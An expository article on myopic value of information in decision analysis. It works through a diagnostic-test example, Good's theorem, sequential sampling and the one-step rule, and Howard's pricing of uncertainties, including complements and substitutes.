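# Myopic Value of Information in Decision Analysis

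## What one observation is worth before a decision

Decision analysis is the study of how to choose well when the outcome depends on facts the decision maker does not know. Probabilities measure how likely she thinks each possible state of affairs is, and utilities measure how good each outcome would be for her. The best choice is the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

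A decision maker can often gather information before choosing. A doctor can order a blood test before treating a patient, and an oil company can commission a seismic survey before drilling. These observations can be expensive, slow or uncomfortable, so the decision maker needs to estimate what the result would be worth. The full value is hard to calculate when many observations are available, because the value of the blood test may depend on which scan the doctor would order after seeing the result. The myopic value of information simplifies the problem by considering a single observation. It is the expected utility of deciding after that observation, minus the expected utility of the best decision available now. It is called myopic, or short-sighted, because it ignores any observations that might follow.

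Valuing each test as if the decision would come right after it saves a lot of work. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a 1991 conference paper, that the number of possible test sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests. Builders of diagnostic programs therefore valued tests this way.

### The definition

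Call the decision D and its options d. Let e stand for everything the decision maker already knows, and let h range over the possible states of whatever she is unsure about, such as whether a patient has a disease. If U(d, h) is the utility of choosing d when h is the case, then the expected utility of d is

EU(d|e) = Σₕ P(h|e) · U(d, h)

and the best she can do now is max_d EU(d|e), the largest of these numbers.

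Suppose she can first observe a chance variable A, an uncertain quantity with possible states a. Once she sees which state A is in, she revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule: she multiplies the old probability of each h by the probability of seeing a if h were true, then rescales so that the total is 1. Her options now have new expected utilities, EU(d|e, a), and she takes the highest. Before looking, she does not know which a she will see, so she averages over the possible results. The myopic value of information is

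VOI(A|e) = Σₐ P(a|e) · max_d EU(d|e, a) − max_d EU(d|e)

Dittmer and Jensen (2013) start from this formula in their 1997 paper, *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams*. They explicitly assume that, at any time, the decision maker can ask for the state of "at most one of the variables". They also note that some observations come too late to inform a decision. For example, a farmer cannot observe May's fungus attack before deciding whether to spray in April, because the spraying affects the attack.

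The net value of an observation is its value of information minus its cost, measured in the same units. A decision maker who can make only this one observation should make it when the net value is positive.

### One test for one disease

A doctor thinks a patient has a disease with probability 0.3. Waiting has utility 0 if he is diseased and 100 if he is healthy. Treating him has utility 80 if he is diseased and 90 if he is healthy, since the treatment has side effects. The expected utility of treating is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 90 = 87, and that of waiting is 70, so without more information she treats him.

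A test is positive with probability 0.9 if the patient is diseased and 0.2 if he is healthy. The overall probability of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.3 to 0.27/0.41, about 0.66, and a negative one lowers it to 0.03/0.59, about 0.05. Each cell below is the probability of a result multiplied by the expected utility of an option after that result.

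| | Positive (0.41) | Negative (0.59) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 34.2 | 52.8 | 87.0 |
| Wait | 14.0 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Better of the two | 34.2 | 56.0 | 90.2 |

She treats after a positive result and waits after a negative one. That plan has expected utility 90.2, so the test is worth 90.2 − 87 = 3.2. Positive results add nothing to this value, because she would have treated those patients without the test. Healthy patients who test negative (probability 0.56) avoid a needless treatment and gain 10 each, while diseased patients who test negative (probability 0.03) go untreated and lose 80 each. The expected net gain is 5.6 − 2.4 = 3.2.

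If she could learn for certain whether the patient has the disease, her expected utility would be 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94. Perfect information is therefore worth 7, and no test for this disease, however accurate, can be worth more. This limit is useful because it can be calculated without knowing the test's error rates. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* gives an example in which a perfect weather forecast raises the expected utility of an umbrella decision from 77 to 91, so no real forecast can be worth more than 14. Poh and Horvitz prove a general version in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013, originally 1996). If one variable is related to utility only through another, and the decision affects neither, observing the first is never worth more than observing the second.

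With two options and two states, there is a threshold probability at which the doctor is indifferent. Heckerman and colleagues write it as C/(C + B), where C is what a healthy patient loses by being treated and B is what a diseased patient gains. Here C is 10 and B is 80, so the threshold is 1/9, or about 0.11. She should treat above it and wait below it, so a test result matters only if it moves the probability of disease across the threshold. Suppose a weaker test is positive with probability 0.6 in the diseased and 0.2 in the healthy. The probability of disease would be about 0.56 after a positive result and 0.18 after a negative one. Both are above 0.11, so she treats regardless and the test is worth nothing, even though it gives her information about the patient.

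The original test also has no value for some patients. If the initial probability of disease is above 0.5, treatment is the better option even after a negative result, and if it is below about 0.027, even a positive result does not justify treatment. Between those limits, the value rises to a peak of about 6.2 at the threshold where the doctor has no preference between treating and not treating. According to *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008), Delquié had already proved a similar result beyond this example, showing that under a restriction on how the probabilities vary, the gain in expected utility is greatest when the decision maker is indifferent between her two options.

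### Why a free observation cannot lower expected utility

The table also shows why the myopic value of information is never negative. Without the test, the doctor must pick one row and accept its total, but with the test she can pick the better cell in each column. That cell is at least as large as the one in the row she would have picked, so the sum of the column maxima is at least the best row total.

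Let d* be the best current option. For every result a, max_d EU(d|e, a) is at least EU(d*|e, a). Multiplying both sides by P(a|e) and summing over the results gives the expected utility of deciding after the observation on the left. The right side becomes EU(d*|e), because averaging the revised expectations of a fixed option gives back the original expectation. The two sides are equal only if one option is best after every result that could occur, as in the case of the weaker test above.

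The value of the test can also be seen on a graph of the expected utility of the doctor's best option against p, the probability of disease. Treating gives the line 90 − 10p and waiting gives 100 − 100p, so the graph follows whichever line is higher and has a kink at p = 1/9. The graph is convex, meaning that a straight segment between any two of its points never runs below it. The test will move p from 0.3 to either 0.05 or 0.66. At p = 0.3, the segment joining the graph's points at 0.05 and 0.66 has a height of 90.2, while the graph has a height of 87. The difference of 3.2 is the value of the test.

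De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, defines the value of information this way for any number of states, as the average height of the graph after the update minus its height before. The graph is the highest of a family of straight lines or planes, so it is convex and the value is never negative. His main theorem is that one decision problem makes every possible observation at least as valuable as a second problem does exactly when the first amounts to the second plus a separate, parallel problem. Giving the decision maker more options is not enough. If the doctor had a third option worth 95 whether or not the patient is diseased, she would take it after either result, and the test would be worth nothing.

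Ramsey made this argument in the 1920s, before its best-known statement appeared. His note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990) draws the convex curve and marks the gain as the length of a vertical segment. He assumed that the decision maker can adjust her action continuously, as when choosing the dose of a drug. His curve therefore has no straight stretches, and any relevant evidence has a strictly positive value. The doctor's curve has straight stretches, where informative tests can be worthless, because she can only treat or not treat.

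The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967, in answer to a puzzle about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, trace Good's predecessors. Besides Ramsey, they include the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who gave a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage, who proved a version in 1954.

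Skyrms spells out several conditions on Good's conclusion. The observation must not change what is being observed. His counterexample is a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The decision maker must also be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. If she expects to draw the wrong lesson from a test, or to choose a worse option despite drawing the right one, she may do better without the test.

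Whether the theorem holds also depends on the theory of choice. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, which scores an act partly by what the act is evidence of. Suppose an experimenter offers you a closed box and a visible $1,000. She has put a million dollars in the box only if she predicted that you would take the box alone. She now offers to let you look inside. An evidential decision theorist will refuse, because he foresees that after looking he would take both, which he regards as a sign that the box is empty. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that the theorem also fails to carry over to imprecise probabilities, which represent beliefs too vague for single numbers, under the plausible decision rules for handling them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls Good's unqualified conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

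These exceptions rarely matter for the doctor. If the test can injure the patient, she can usually count the injury as a cost. But the guarantee holds only in expectation. Three patients in a hundred are diseased and test negative, and they are worse off because she tested them.

### Utility gained and price paid

The 3.2 is a difference on the doctor's utility scale, and it is not a price. When the outcomes are sums of money, one can also ask for the buying price: the most that the decision maker would pay for the observation. It is the amount b that leaves her indifferent between paying to observe and going without,

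Σₐ P(a|e) · max_d E[u(x_d − b) | e, a] = max_d E[u(x_d) | e]

where x_d is the uncertain sum that option d brings, E is the expectation, and u converts money into utility. Since b is inside the function u, there is in general no shortcut to it, and Poh and Horvitz describe the calculation as an iterative one.

A risk-neutral decision maker values an uncertain sum at its average, so her utility is linear in money. If she measures utility in dollars, the buying price of an observation equals the difference in expected utility with and without it. For anyone else the two generally differ, but the price is still easy to find under a weaker condition, the delta property. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that she would find just as good. She has the delta property if adding the same amount to every outcome of any gamble raises its certainty equivalent by exactly that amount.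 The buying price is then the certainty equivalent with the observation minus the certainty equivalent without it. In *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Abbas and Hazen (2025) prove that the price equals this difference in every problem only if the utility function is linear or exponential.

A course exercise, *Solutions to Tutorial #7* (2024), gives an example with the exponential utility function u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/5000). Free information about one uncertainty raises expected utility from 0.048771 to 0.057702. The difference, 0.008931, is in units of utility, not dollars. Converting each expected utility to a certainty equivalent gives $250.00 and $297.17, so the information is worth $47.17.

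Risk aversion can raise the value of information. Bickel considers an oil company deciding whether to drill a well whose value follows a normal distribution with mean $10 million and standard deviation $20 million. Perfect information about the well is worth $3.96 million to a risk-neutral company, and $4.90 million to one with an exponential utility function and a risk tolerance (the parameter set to 5000 in the formula above) of $100 million. Bickel's formulas value a seismic survey that has a correlation of 0.5 with the well's value at roughly $0.8 million for the risk-neutral company and $1.3 million for the risk-averse one. The survey costs $2 million, so neither should buy it. Both values are well below the roughly $2 million you would get by assuming that a correlation of 0.5 makes the survey worth half as much as perfect information.

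The choice between measuring information by the expected utility it adds and by the most one should pay for it matters most when comparing observations from different decisions. Abbas and Hazen describe two departments that share an exponential utility function with a risk tolerance of $3,000. The first can take nothing or an even gamble on winning or losing $1,000. The second can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble that pays $2,000 with probability 0.9 and loses $2,000 otherwise. Learning the gamble's outcome in advance adds more expected utility for the first department (0.142 against 0.123), but the second should be willing to pay more for it (about $620 against $460). The second department is choosing among better prospects, where the utility curve is flatter and each unit of utility corresponds to more dollars. Within a single decision, the two measures always rank observations the same way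 if the utility function is linear or exponential.

Comparing value with cost takes more care than ranking does, because a cost in dollars cannot be subtracted from a gain in utility. Heckerman and colleagues assume the delta property, so their net value is the price minus the cost. If that property doesn't hold, the decision maker can deduct the cost from every outcome and compare the resulting expected utilities, without finding the price.

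### One observation, a repeated rule, a batch and a plan

The formula gives the value of one observation, assuming that a decision follows it. In practice, people usually apply it repeatedly. They compute the net value of every available observation, make the one with the highest positive value, update their probabilities, and repeat until no observation has a positive net value. This procedure is called the one-step rule. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Value of Information* to decide when a language model should ask its user a question.

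Heckerman and colleagues observe that the procedure is "inconsistent with its own assumptions", since each round assumes that the next observation is the last, when it may not be. In the disease example, suppose that the doctor can repeat the test with independent errors, losing 1 unit of utility each time. After a negative result, the repeat has a myopic value of about 1.8, so the rule tells her to go on, although the original 3.2 did not include that possibility. If one observation has positive net value, then observing and deciding beats deciding now, so the rule never continues when she ought to stop. But it can stop too early, when no single observation has positive net value but some pair does, and it can start with the wrong observation. Krause and Guestrin note in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014, first appeared in 2009) that this kind of step-by-step choice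 has no performance guarantee in general.

A batch is a set of observations that the decision maker commits to before she sees any result. In Krause and Guestrin's example, a building has temperature sensors that use scarce energy, and an engineer might fix in advance which sensors will take readings. The formula above also values a batch if A stands for the whole set of readings, so a "myopic" estimate can cover several measurements. In *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009), one step can be a fixed number of measurements "with no deliberation between", and the estimate is myopic because it ignores everything after that step. With a batch, the decision maker may pay for results that can no longer change her decision. A doctor who orders two copies of the test together pays for the second even when the first is positive and already settles her decision.

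Under a conditional plan, the results so far determine whether to stop or which observation to make next. The engineer might read the lobby sensor first and check the top floor only if the lobby is warm. The doctor might treat after a positive result and repeat the test after a negative one. A batch is a conditional plan that ignores the results along the way, so the best plan is at least as good as the best batch, as long as there is no penalty for waiting for results. The one-step rule also produces a conditional plan, though not always the best one. An observation's nonmyopic value is its value under the best plan, including the value of later observations it may lead to. Finding the best plan takes a recursion that starts from the last possible observation and works backward.

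## 1947 to 1961: Sequential sampling and the full plan

Statisticians learned to find the best conditional plan well before decision analysts began to calculate the value of single observations. The problem arose from weapons testing during the Second World War, when the US Navy compared types of shell by firing a preset number of rounds. An experienced ordnance officer might see after the first few hundred rounds that firing the remaining thousands would be a waste. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis tried to turn that intuition into a statistical rule, failed, and took the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald.

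Wald's answer was the sequential probability ratio test, which the lecture notes *Optimal Stopping and Applications* date to a 1945 paper and his 1947 book *Sequential Analysis*. After each round, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. If this ratio rises above an upper limit, she accepts the first hypothesis, and if it falls below a lower limit, she accepts the second. Otherwise, she fires another round.

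The doctor is in the same position if she can repeat her test as often as she likes, with independent errors. Each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each negative result divides them by 8. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* explain that Wald's rule is the best plan for this kind of problem. Given a cost for each kind of mistake and a constant price per test, she should keep testing while the probability of disease lies between two limits. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) later treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one general decision problem.

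Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, extended sequential sampling beyond the choice between two hypotheses. At each stage, the decision maker either stops and takes one of several actions, or pays to sample further. They describe the best procedure under very general assumptions, and solve it explicitly for two actions and a constant cost per observation. They first find the best "truncated" procedure, where sampling must end after a given number of observations, and then remove the limit (see the paper's table of contents, reproduced in Parmigiani, 2012, *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*).

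They did this research at the RAND Corporation. Richard Bellman, another mathematician there, coined the term "dynamic programming" in 1950 for this kind of backward reasoning. According to *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (2018), he said he chose the name to hide that he was doing mathematics. The same article lists Wald's 1947 work among the earliest applications, next to a 1944 study of hydroelectric reservoirs.

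### The recursion

Let V(e) be the expected utility of a decision maker who knows e and will follow the best plan from here on. She can stop, which gives her max_d EU(d|e). Or she can make some observation A and pay its cost c_A, in units of utility. With probability P(a|e) she will then know a as well as e, and her best plan from that point is worth V(e, a). She takes the best of these possibilities:

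V(e) = max{ max_d EU(d|e), max_A [ −c_A + Σₐ P(a|e) · V(e, a) ] }

This line covers all the choices that Chernoff lists in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*: whether to experiment further, which experiment to do next, and what to decide at the end. If you replace V(e, a) with max_d EU(d|e, a) and subtract max_d EU(d|e) from the expression in square brackets, you get the net myopic value of A.

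Because V appears on both sides, she has to solve the equation from the end. When no observations remain, V(e) is the expected utility of the best decision. From those values she computes V for every state of knowledge with one observation left, then for every state with two left, and so on back to the present.

Suppose the doctor can run her test up to three times, at a cost of 1 each. She begins with the rows for two results, since only one test can follow them. The values leave out the cost of tests she has already run.

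| Results so far | Probability of disease | Decide now | Test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive | 0.90 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| One of each | 0.19 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Two negative | 0.01 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| One positive | 0.66 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| One negative | 0.05 | 94.9 | 96.6 |
| None | 0.30 | 87.0 | 90.3 |

After one positive and one negative result, she would treat the patient if she had to decide then, for an expected utility of 88.1. If she ordered a third test, she would treat after a positive result and wait after a negative one, and the test is worth its cost. After two matching results, a third test could not change her decision, so ordering it would lower the expected utility by 1. She then uses the higher expected utility from each of these rows to fill in the "test again" column for one positive result and for one negative result, and uses those two rows to fill in the last row.

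The best plan is therefore to test until two results agree and then act on them. Under this plan, the first test has a net value of 3.3, compared with a net myopic value of 2.2.

### How large the recursion gets

This example is small because the tests are identical. Only the numbers of positive and negative results matter, so 20 repeats would give only 231 states of knowledge. With m different tests, each can be positive, negative or not yet done, which makes 3^m states, or 27 for three tests, 59,049 for ten, and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

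In each state, the decision maker also has to value every test she has not yet made. For twenty tests, that comes to about 23 billion valuations. Under the one-step rule, she values 20 tests, then 19, then 18, and so on, for at most 210 valuations in total. The full plan requires even more valuations when each test has more possible results. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter of the optimal stopping notes, describes a problem with 20 successive observations, each with ten possible values, as already too large for a computer unless it has some structure to exploit. Later hardness proofs make a general shortcut unlikely.

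### Valuing the whole sample at once

One way to avoid the recursion is to choose the whole sample in advance. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed this approach at Harvard Business School in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They distinguish terminal analysis, which is choosing an act after seeing the data, from preposterior analysis, which is choosing the experiment beforehand. For a single test, preposterior analysis calculates the myopic value of information, and Raiffa and Schlaifer extend it to samples of any size. They call the gain over deciding now the value of sample information, and this value minus the cost of the sample the net gain of sampling.

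Raiffa and Schlaifer knew that their "fixed" mode of analysis leaves something out. They contrast it with a "sequential" mode, in which the analyst asks whether a second experiment is worth doing if the first gives a particular result. Their book covers only problems for which the fixed mode is more convenient. The fixed mode doesn't require a fixed number of observations. An inspector who samples until she finds the tenth defective item can use it, as long as she calculates the value of the experiment as a whole. Raiffa and Schlaifer did not try to find the best of all possible courses of action, a task they considered "hopeless".

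In the course slides *Meeting 12*, a shop must decide whether to stock 100 units of a new product, 50 or none. It does not know whether 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of customers would buy the product. Under its current beliefs, stocking 50 has the highest expected payoff, 7.8. Asking a customer costs 0.5.

| Customers asked | Value of the sample | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
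| 2 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 2.50 | −0.88 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 5.00 | −2.95 |

The best fixed sample is a single customer, and the shop loses nothing by fixing the sample size in advance. If the first customer would buy, the shop should stock 100 units, and one more answer could not change that. If the first customer would not buy, asking a second is worth 0.34, which is less than the cost of asking. Working through the recursion confirms that the best plan is to ask one customer and stop.

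In other problems, fixing the sample size in advance makes the expected loss much higher. *Sequential Decisions* describes an observation that either reveals the truth or gives no information at all. Suppose it reveals the truth half the time and costs 1, a wrong decision costs 100, and the decision maker's current choice has a 0.3 chance of being wrong. If she commits to n observations, her expected loss is 30 × 0.5ⁿ + n, which has a minimum of about 5.9 at n = 4. If she observes one at a time until she learns the truth, she needs two observations on average, so her expected loss is 2.

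The one-step rule leads her to the best plan here, even though it estimates the first observation's net value at 14, half the true value of 28. An uninformative result leaves her where she started, so she applies the same estimate and observes again.

### Why the one-step rule can stop too early but not too late

The recursion supplies a proof that the one-step rule never continues when the decision maker ought to stop. Suppose that some observation A has a positive net myopic value:

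−c_A + Σₐ P(a|e) · max_d EU(d|e, a) > max_d EU(d|e)

Whatever a turns out to be, one of the plans open to the decision maker is to decide immediately. So V(e, a) is at least max_d EU(d|e, a). Putting V(e, a) in its place can only raise the left side, which gives

−c_A + Σₐ P(a|e) · V(e, a) > max_d EU(d|e)

The left side is the value of observing A and then following the best plan, and the right side is the value of stopping, so continuing is better.

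The converse is false, as the doctor's table shows. After one positive result, she will treat the patient whatever a second test shows, so the second test has a myopic value of zero and she stops under the one-step rule. But the best plan is to test again. If the second result is negative, the probability of disease falls to 0.19 and a third test becomes well worth doing. This possibility makes the second test worth 0.3 more than its cost. Following the one-step rule throughout loses little in this case, giving an expected utility of 90.2 compared with 90.3 for the best plan.

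The mistake can lose much more when there are different observations to choose from. Suppose the doctor could also order a scan whose meaning depends on the patient's blood type. In half of patients the scan is bright if they are diseased and dark if they are healthy, and in the other half it is the reverse. Neither the scan nor the blood type alone gives any information about the disease, but together they reveal whether the patient has it. That is worth 7 to her, or 5 after paying 1 for each. She can make each observation once. Under the one-step rule, she orders the original test, for a net gain of 2.2, and then stops because neither the scan nor the blood type has any value by itself.

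Even when the rule correctly continues sampling, it may select the wrong observation, and the decision maker may then need more observations than under the best plan.

A natural repair is to look further ahead. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* defines the k-stage look-ahead rule, under which you solve the recursion as if at most k more observations were possible, take the next step, and solve it again. By the same proof, if a plan with at most k more observations beats stopping, then stopping is a mistake. So you can use the one-step rule until it favours stopping, and only then do the longer calculation. After the doctor's first positive result, a two-stage calculation is enough to show that she should test again.

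### The monotone case

In some problems the one-step rule stops at exactly the right time. Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, identified a broad class of these problems, which they called the monotone case. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step rule calls for stopping, it would still call for stopping whatever the further results were. The doctor's problem is not monotone, because the rule calls for stopping after one positive result but would call for a third test if she took a second and it was negative.

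The proof is by induction on the number of observations left. With one left, the one-step calculation is exact, so stopping is optimal whenever the rule favours it. Now suppose two are left and the rule favours stopping. By the monotone condition, the rule would also favour stopping after any result of the next observation, and stopping would then be optimal because only one observation would be left. So V(e, a) equals max_d EU(d|e, a) for every a, and the true value of continuing equals the myopic estimate, which is no higher than the value of stopping. The same argument extends to any finite number of observations.

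Chow and Robbins considered a single sequence of observations, with no choice about what to observe next. If there are several kinds of observation and the condition holds for all of them, the same argument shows that the decision maker stops at the right time, but not that she picked the right observations.

In a standard example, a scientist estimates an unknown mean and loses the square of her error. Her prior is normal with variance 1, and each measurement adds normal noise with variance 1. Her best estimate is the mean of her updated distribution, and her expected loss is its variance, which is 1/(n + 1) after n measurements. The first measurement cuts the variance by 0.5, the second by 0.167, the third by 0.083 and the fourth by 0.05. If a measurement costs 0.06, she should take three. Her total expected loss, including the cost of measuring, is then 0.25 + 0.18 = 0.43, compared with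 0.453 for two measurements and 0.44 for four.

The problem is monotone because the gains shrink steadily, whatever the measurements show. The gains are also known in advance, so she could order all three measurements at once and do just as well. This simple pattern may not hold when the measurements are used to choose among several alternatives, as with the doctor's repeated tests.

Chow and Robbins's own example is a sequence of independent draws from a known distribution, where the reward is the largest draw so far minus the cost of drawing. For example, someone selling a car might receive offers anywhere between $0 and $10,000 with equal probability, each costing her $200 in time and advertising. If she can go back to earlier offers, the expected improvement from one more offer depends only on the best so far, and it falls as the best rises, so the problem is monotone. She should stop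 once her best offer is at least $8,000, because the expected improvement from another is then no more than $200. On average she sees five offers, sells for $9,000 and spends $1,000, so she nets $8,000. Chow and Robbins prove that the expected net reward always equals the threshold in such problems.

If buyers withdraw their offers as soon as she declines, the problem is no longer monotone. The next offer will average $5,000 and cost $200, so under the one-step rule she accepts anything above $4,800 and nets about $7,000 on average. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains that the $8,000 threshold is still the best policy. She should turn down $6,000 because she can keep waiting for a better offer, and the one-step calculation leaves out that option.

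The theorem needs extra conditions when there is no limit on the number of observations. In a game from *Sequential Decisions*, a player flips a fair coin as many times as she likes. She can stop and collect $2 after one head, $5.33 after two in a row and $12 after three, and the reward slightly more than doubles with each further head, but if she flips a tail she loses everything. One more flip always raises her expected winnings, so under the one-step rule she keeps going until she gets a tail and ends with nothing. The game is monotone but has no best plan, because planning for a longer run of flips is always better in expectation. Chow and Robbins's conditions rule out such cases. Such cases also can't arise in an ordinary decision with bounded utilities and a fixed cost per observation, because a long enough plan costs more than it could ever gain.

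Small changes to the estimation problem can also break the monotone condition. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate how often a machine fails. Her prior for the failure rate is exponential with a mean of 0.01 failures a day, and she again loses the square of her error. Watching the machine for a day costs 1 millionth of a unit of loss and would reduce her expected loss by 0.99 millionths, so under the one-step rule she does not watch at all. But if she watched and the machine failed that day, both her estimate and the variance would roughly double, and more days of watching would be worth their cost.

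The two-stage rule also fails on this example, by a very small margin. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a better plan, which is to watch for one day and, if the machine fails, watch for another forty. This plan comes from comparing plans with two possible stopping times, however far ahead those times are. The comparison takes hardly more computation than the two-stage rule.

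## 1966 to 1975: Pricing uncertainties one at a time and together

Raiffa and Schlaifer's method shows how much evidence of one kind to collect. But a business decision usually depends on several unknown quantities of different kinds, and a manager has to choose which to investigate. In his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, put a price in money on each uncertainty so that the manager could compare them.

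Howard contrasted his theory with Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures information by probabilities alone. If you are as likely to lose all your assets on the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Howard argued that a measure of information for decision makers must also count what the events would cost or earn them.

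### Howard's clairvoyant

Howard imagined a clairvoyant who would reveal the true value of an uncertain quantity for a fee. The value of clairvoyance is the myopic value of perfect information about that quantity, with profit as the utility. It is the most that any study of the quantity could be worth, and Howard compared it to the Carnot engine, the ideal against which engineers measure real engines.

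In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or how low its competitors will bid. If its bid is below the lowest rival bid, it wins and earns its bid minus its cost. Otherwise it earns nothing. Howard treats the two unknowns as independent, with the cost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the lowest rival bid equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. With a unit of $96,000, which makes his results round numbers, the cost is at most $96,000 and the lowest rival bid is at most $192,000.

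A company that bids b, in Howard's units, wins with probability 1 − b/2 and earns b − 1/2 on average when it wins. Its expected profit is (1 − b/2)(b − 1/2), which is highest at b = 5/4. So it should bid $120,000, which wins three times in eight and gives an expected profit of $27,000.

| The clairvoyant reveals | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of clairvoyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $120,000 | $27,000 | – |
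| The company's cost | $96,000 plus half the cost | $28,000 | $1,000 |
| The lowest rival bid | Just below it, if it is above $48,000; otherwise no bid | $54,000 | $27,000 |
| Both | Just below the rival bid, if it is above the cost; otherwise no bid | $56,000 | $29,000 |

Learning its own cost is worth little to the company. Its best bid ranges only from $96,000 to $144,000, and a bid of $120,000 does almost as well whatever the cost turns out to be. Howard concludes that the company should not hire cost accountants unless they charge well under $1,000. Learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, although its range is only twice as wide, because the company can use that information to control whether it wins.

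Knowing both the cost and the rival bid is worth $29,000, but their separate values add up to only $28,000. Howard stressed that this can happen even when the uncertainties are independent. Knowing the cost is worth $1,000 on its own and $2,000 to a company that already knows the rival bid. If the company knows only the rival bid, it makes two kinds of mistake. It undercuts a $60,000 bid even when the work will cost $80,000, and it stays out against a $40,000 bid even when the work would cost only $20,000. Knowing the cost prevents both mistakes, and each correction is worth $1,000 on average.

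Howard also remarks that a company that knows both quantities can never lose money, whereas a company that knows only one of them could. A company that knows only the rival bid does lose money with probability 1/16, but one that knows only its cost never does, because it always bids at least $96,000 and so never bids below cost. The uninformed company, which bids $120,000, never bids below cost either. Knowing only the rival bid therefore doubles the company's expected profit but adds a risk of loss. In a 1967 sequel, *Value of Information Lotteries*, Howard worked out the full probability distribution of the profit as well as its average.

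The calculation assumes that neither unknown depends on the company's bid. Miller (1974), in *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, a report to the US Defense Department's research agency, explains that if the probabilities of an uncertain quantity depend on the decision maker's choice, so does the value of information about it, even if the information arrives before the choice. Miller and his colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute came to believe that they had to represent such a quantity by more than one random variable. If competitors could see the company's bid and respond, for example, the clairvoyant would have to say how they would respond to each possible bid.

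### Complements and substitutes

Two observations are complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if they are worth less. Howard's two unknowns are mild complements. For an extreme case, suppose someone tosses two fair coins, A and B, and covers them. You can bet on whether they match, winning 1 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong, or you can pass and collect 0.6.

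Either bet wins half the time, so without looking you should pass. If you look only at A, B is still equally likely to match it or not, so you should still pass and the look is worth 0. The same is true of looking only at B. If you look at both coins, you are sure to win 1, so looking at both is worth 0.4. If each look costs 0.1, you stop immediately under the one-step rule and collect 0.6, but you would end up with 0.8 if you paid for both looks.

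The scan and the blood type in the doctor's problem have the same structure as an example theorists often use for complements, a pair of random bits. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), each bit is worth 0 alone, and the two are worth 1/4 together to someone estimating whether they differ. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the same example but reports no complements in the tasks it surveys, in which people and AI models make decisions such as whether an image is a deepfake.

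Chen and Waggoner (2017) give milder examples in *Informational Substitutes*, where a commuter decides whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes for her because they provide much of the same information. The temperature and the dew point tend to be complements because rain is likely when the two are close together, and she needs both to know whether they are.

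The doctor's test and a second one like it, with independent errors, are substitutes. Each is worth 3.2 alone, but the pair is worth 4.24, well below the sum of 6.4. If she runs both, she treats the patient unless both are negative. The second test mainly corrects mistakes left by the first. It reduces how often she fails to treat a diseased patient from 3 percent of the time to 0.3 percent, but she also treats more healthy patients needlessly.

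If the doctor orders tests in a batch, adding up their separate values can make her buy too many. At a price of 2.5 each, the two tests cost 5 and are worth 4.24 together, but adding their separate values gives a net gain of 1.4. The one-step rule avoids this mistake because she recomputes the second test's value after seeing the first result, and the second test is then never worth its price.

### When one observation lowers the value of another

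The same two tests can be substitutes for one patient and complements for another. The table shows how their value changes with the probability of disease before any testing.

| Initial probability of disease | Value of one test | Twice that value | Value of both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 4.80 | 9.60 | 4.96 |
| 0.30 | 3.20 | 6.40 | 4.24 |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 3.52 |
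| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 2.08 |

At 0.2, the second test adds almost nothing to the first. At 0.6 and at 0.02, a single result can't change the doctor's decision, but two negative results would change it at 0.6, and two positive results would change it at 0.02.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove a general rule behind this pattern in *All Substitution Is Local*. When a decision has finitely many options, an observation that could not change the decision by itself never lowers the value of another observation, and may raise it.

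The proof uses the convex graph of the doctor's best expected utility against the probability of disease. A second curve above it shows her expected utility if she will run test B before deciding, and the gap between the curves is the value of B. Running test A first moves the probability of disease up or down. Because both curves are convex, the average height of each after A is at least its height before. The average gap widens if the upper curve's average height rises more than the lower one's, and narrows if it rises less. If the same option is best after every result of A, all the results fall on one straight stretch of the lower curve, so its average height stays the same and the average gap cannot shrink.

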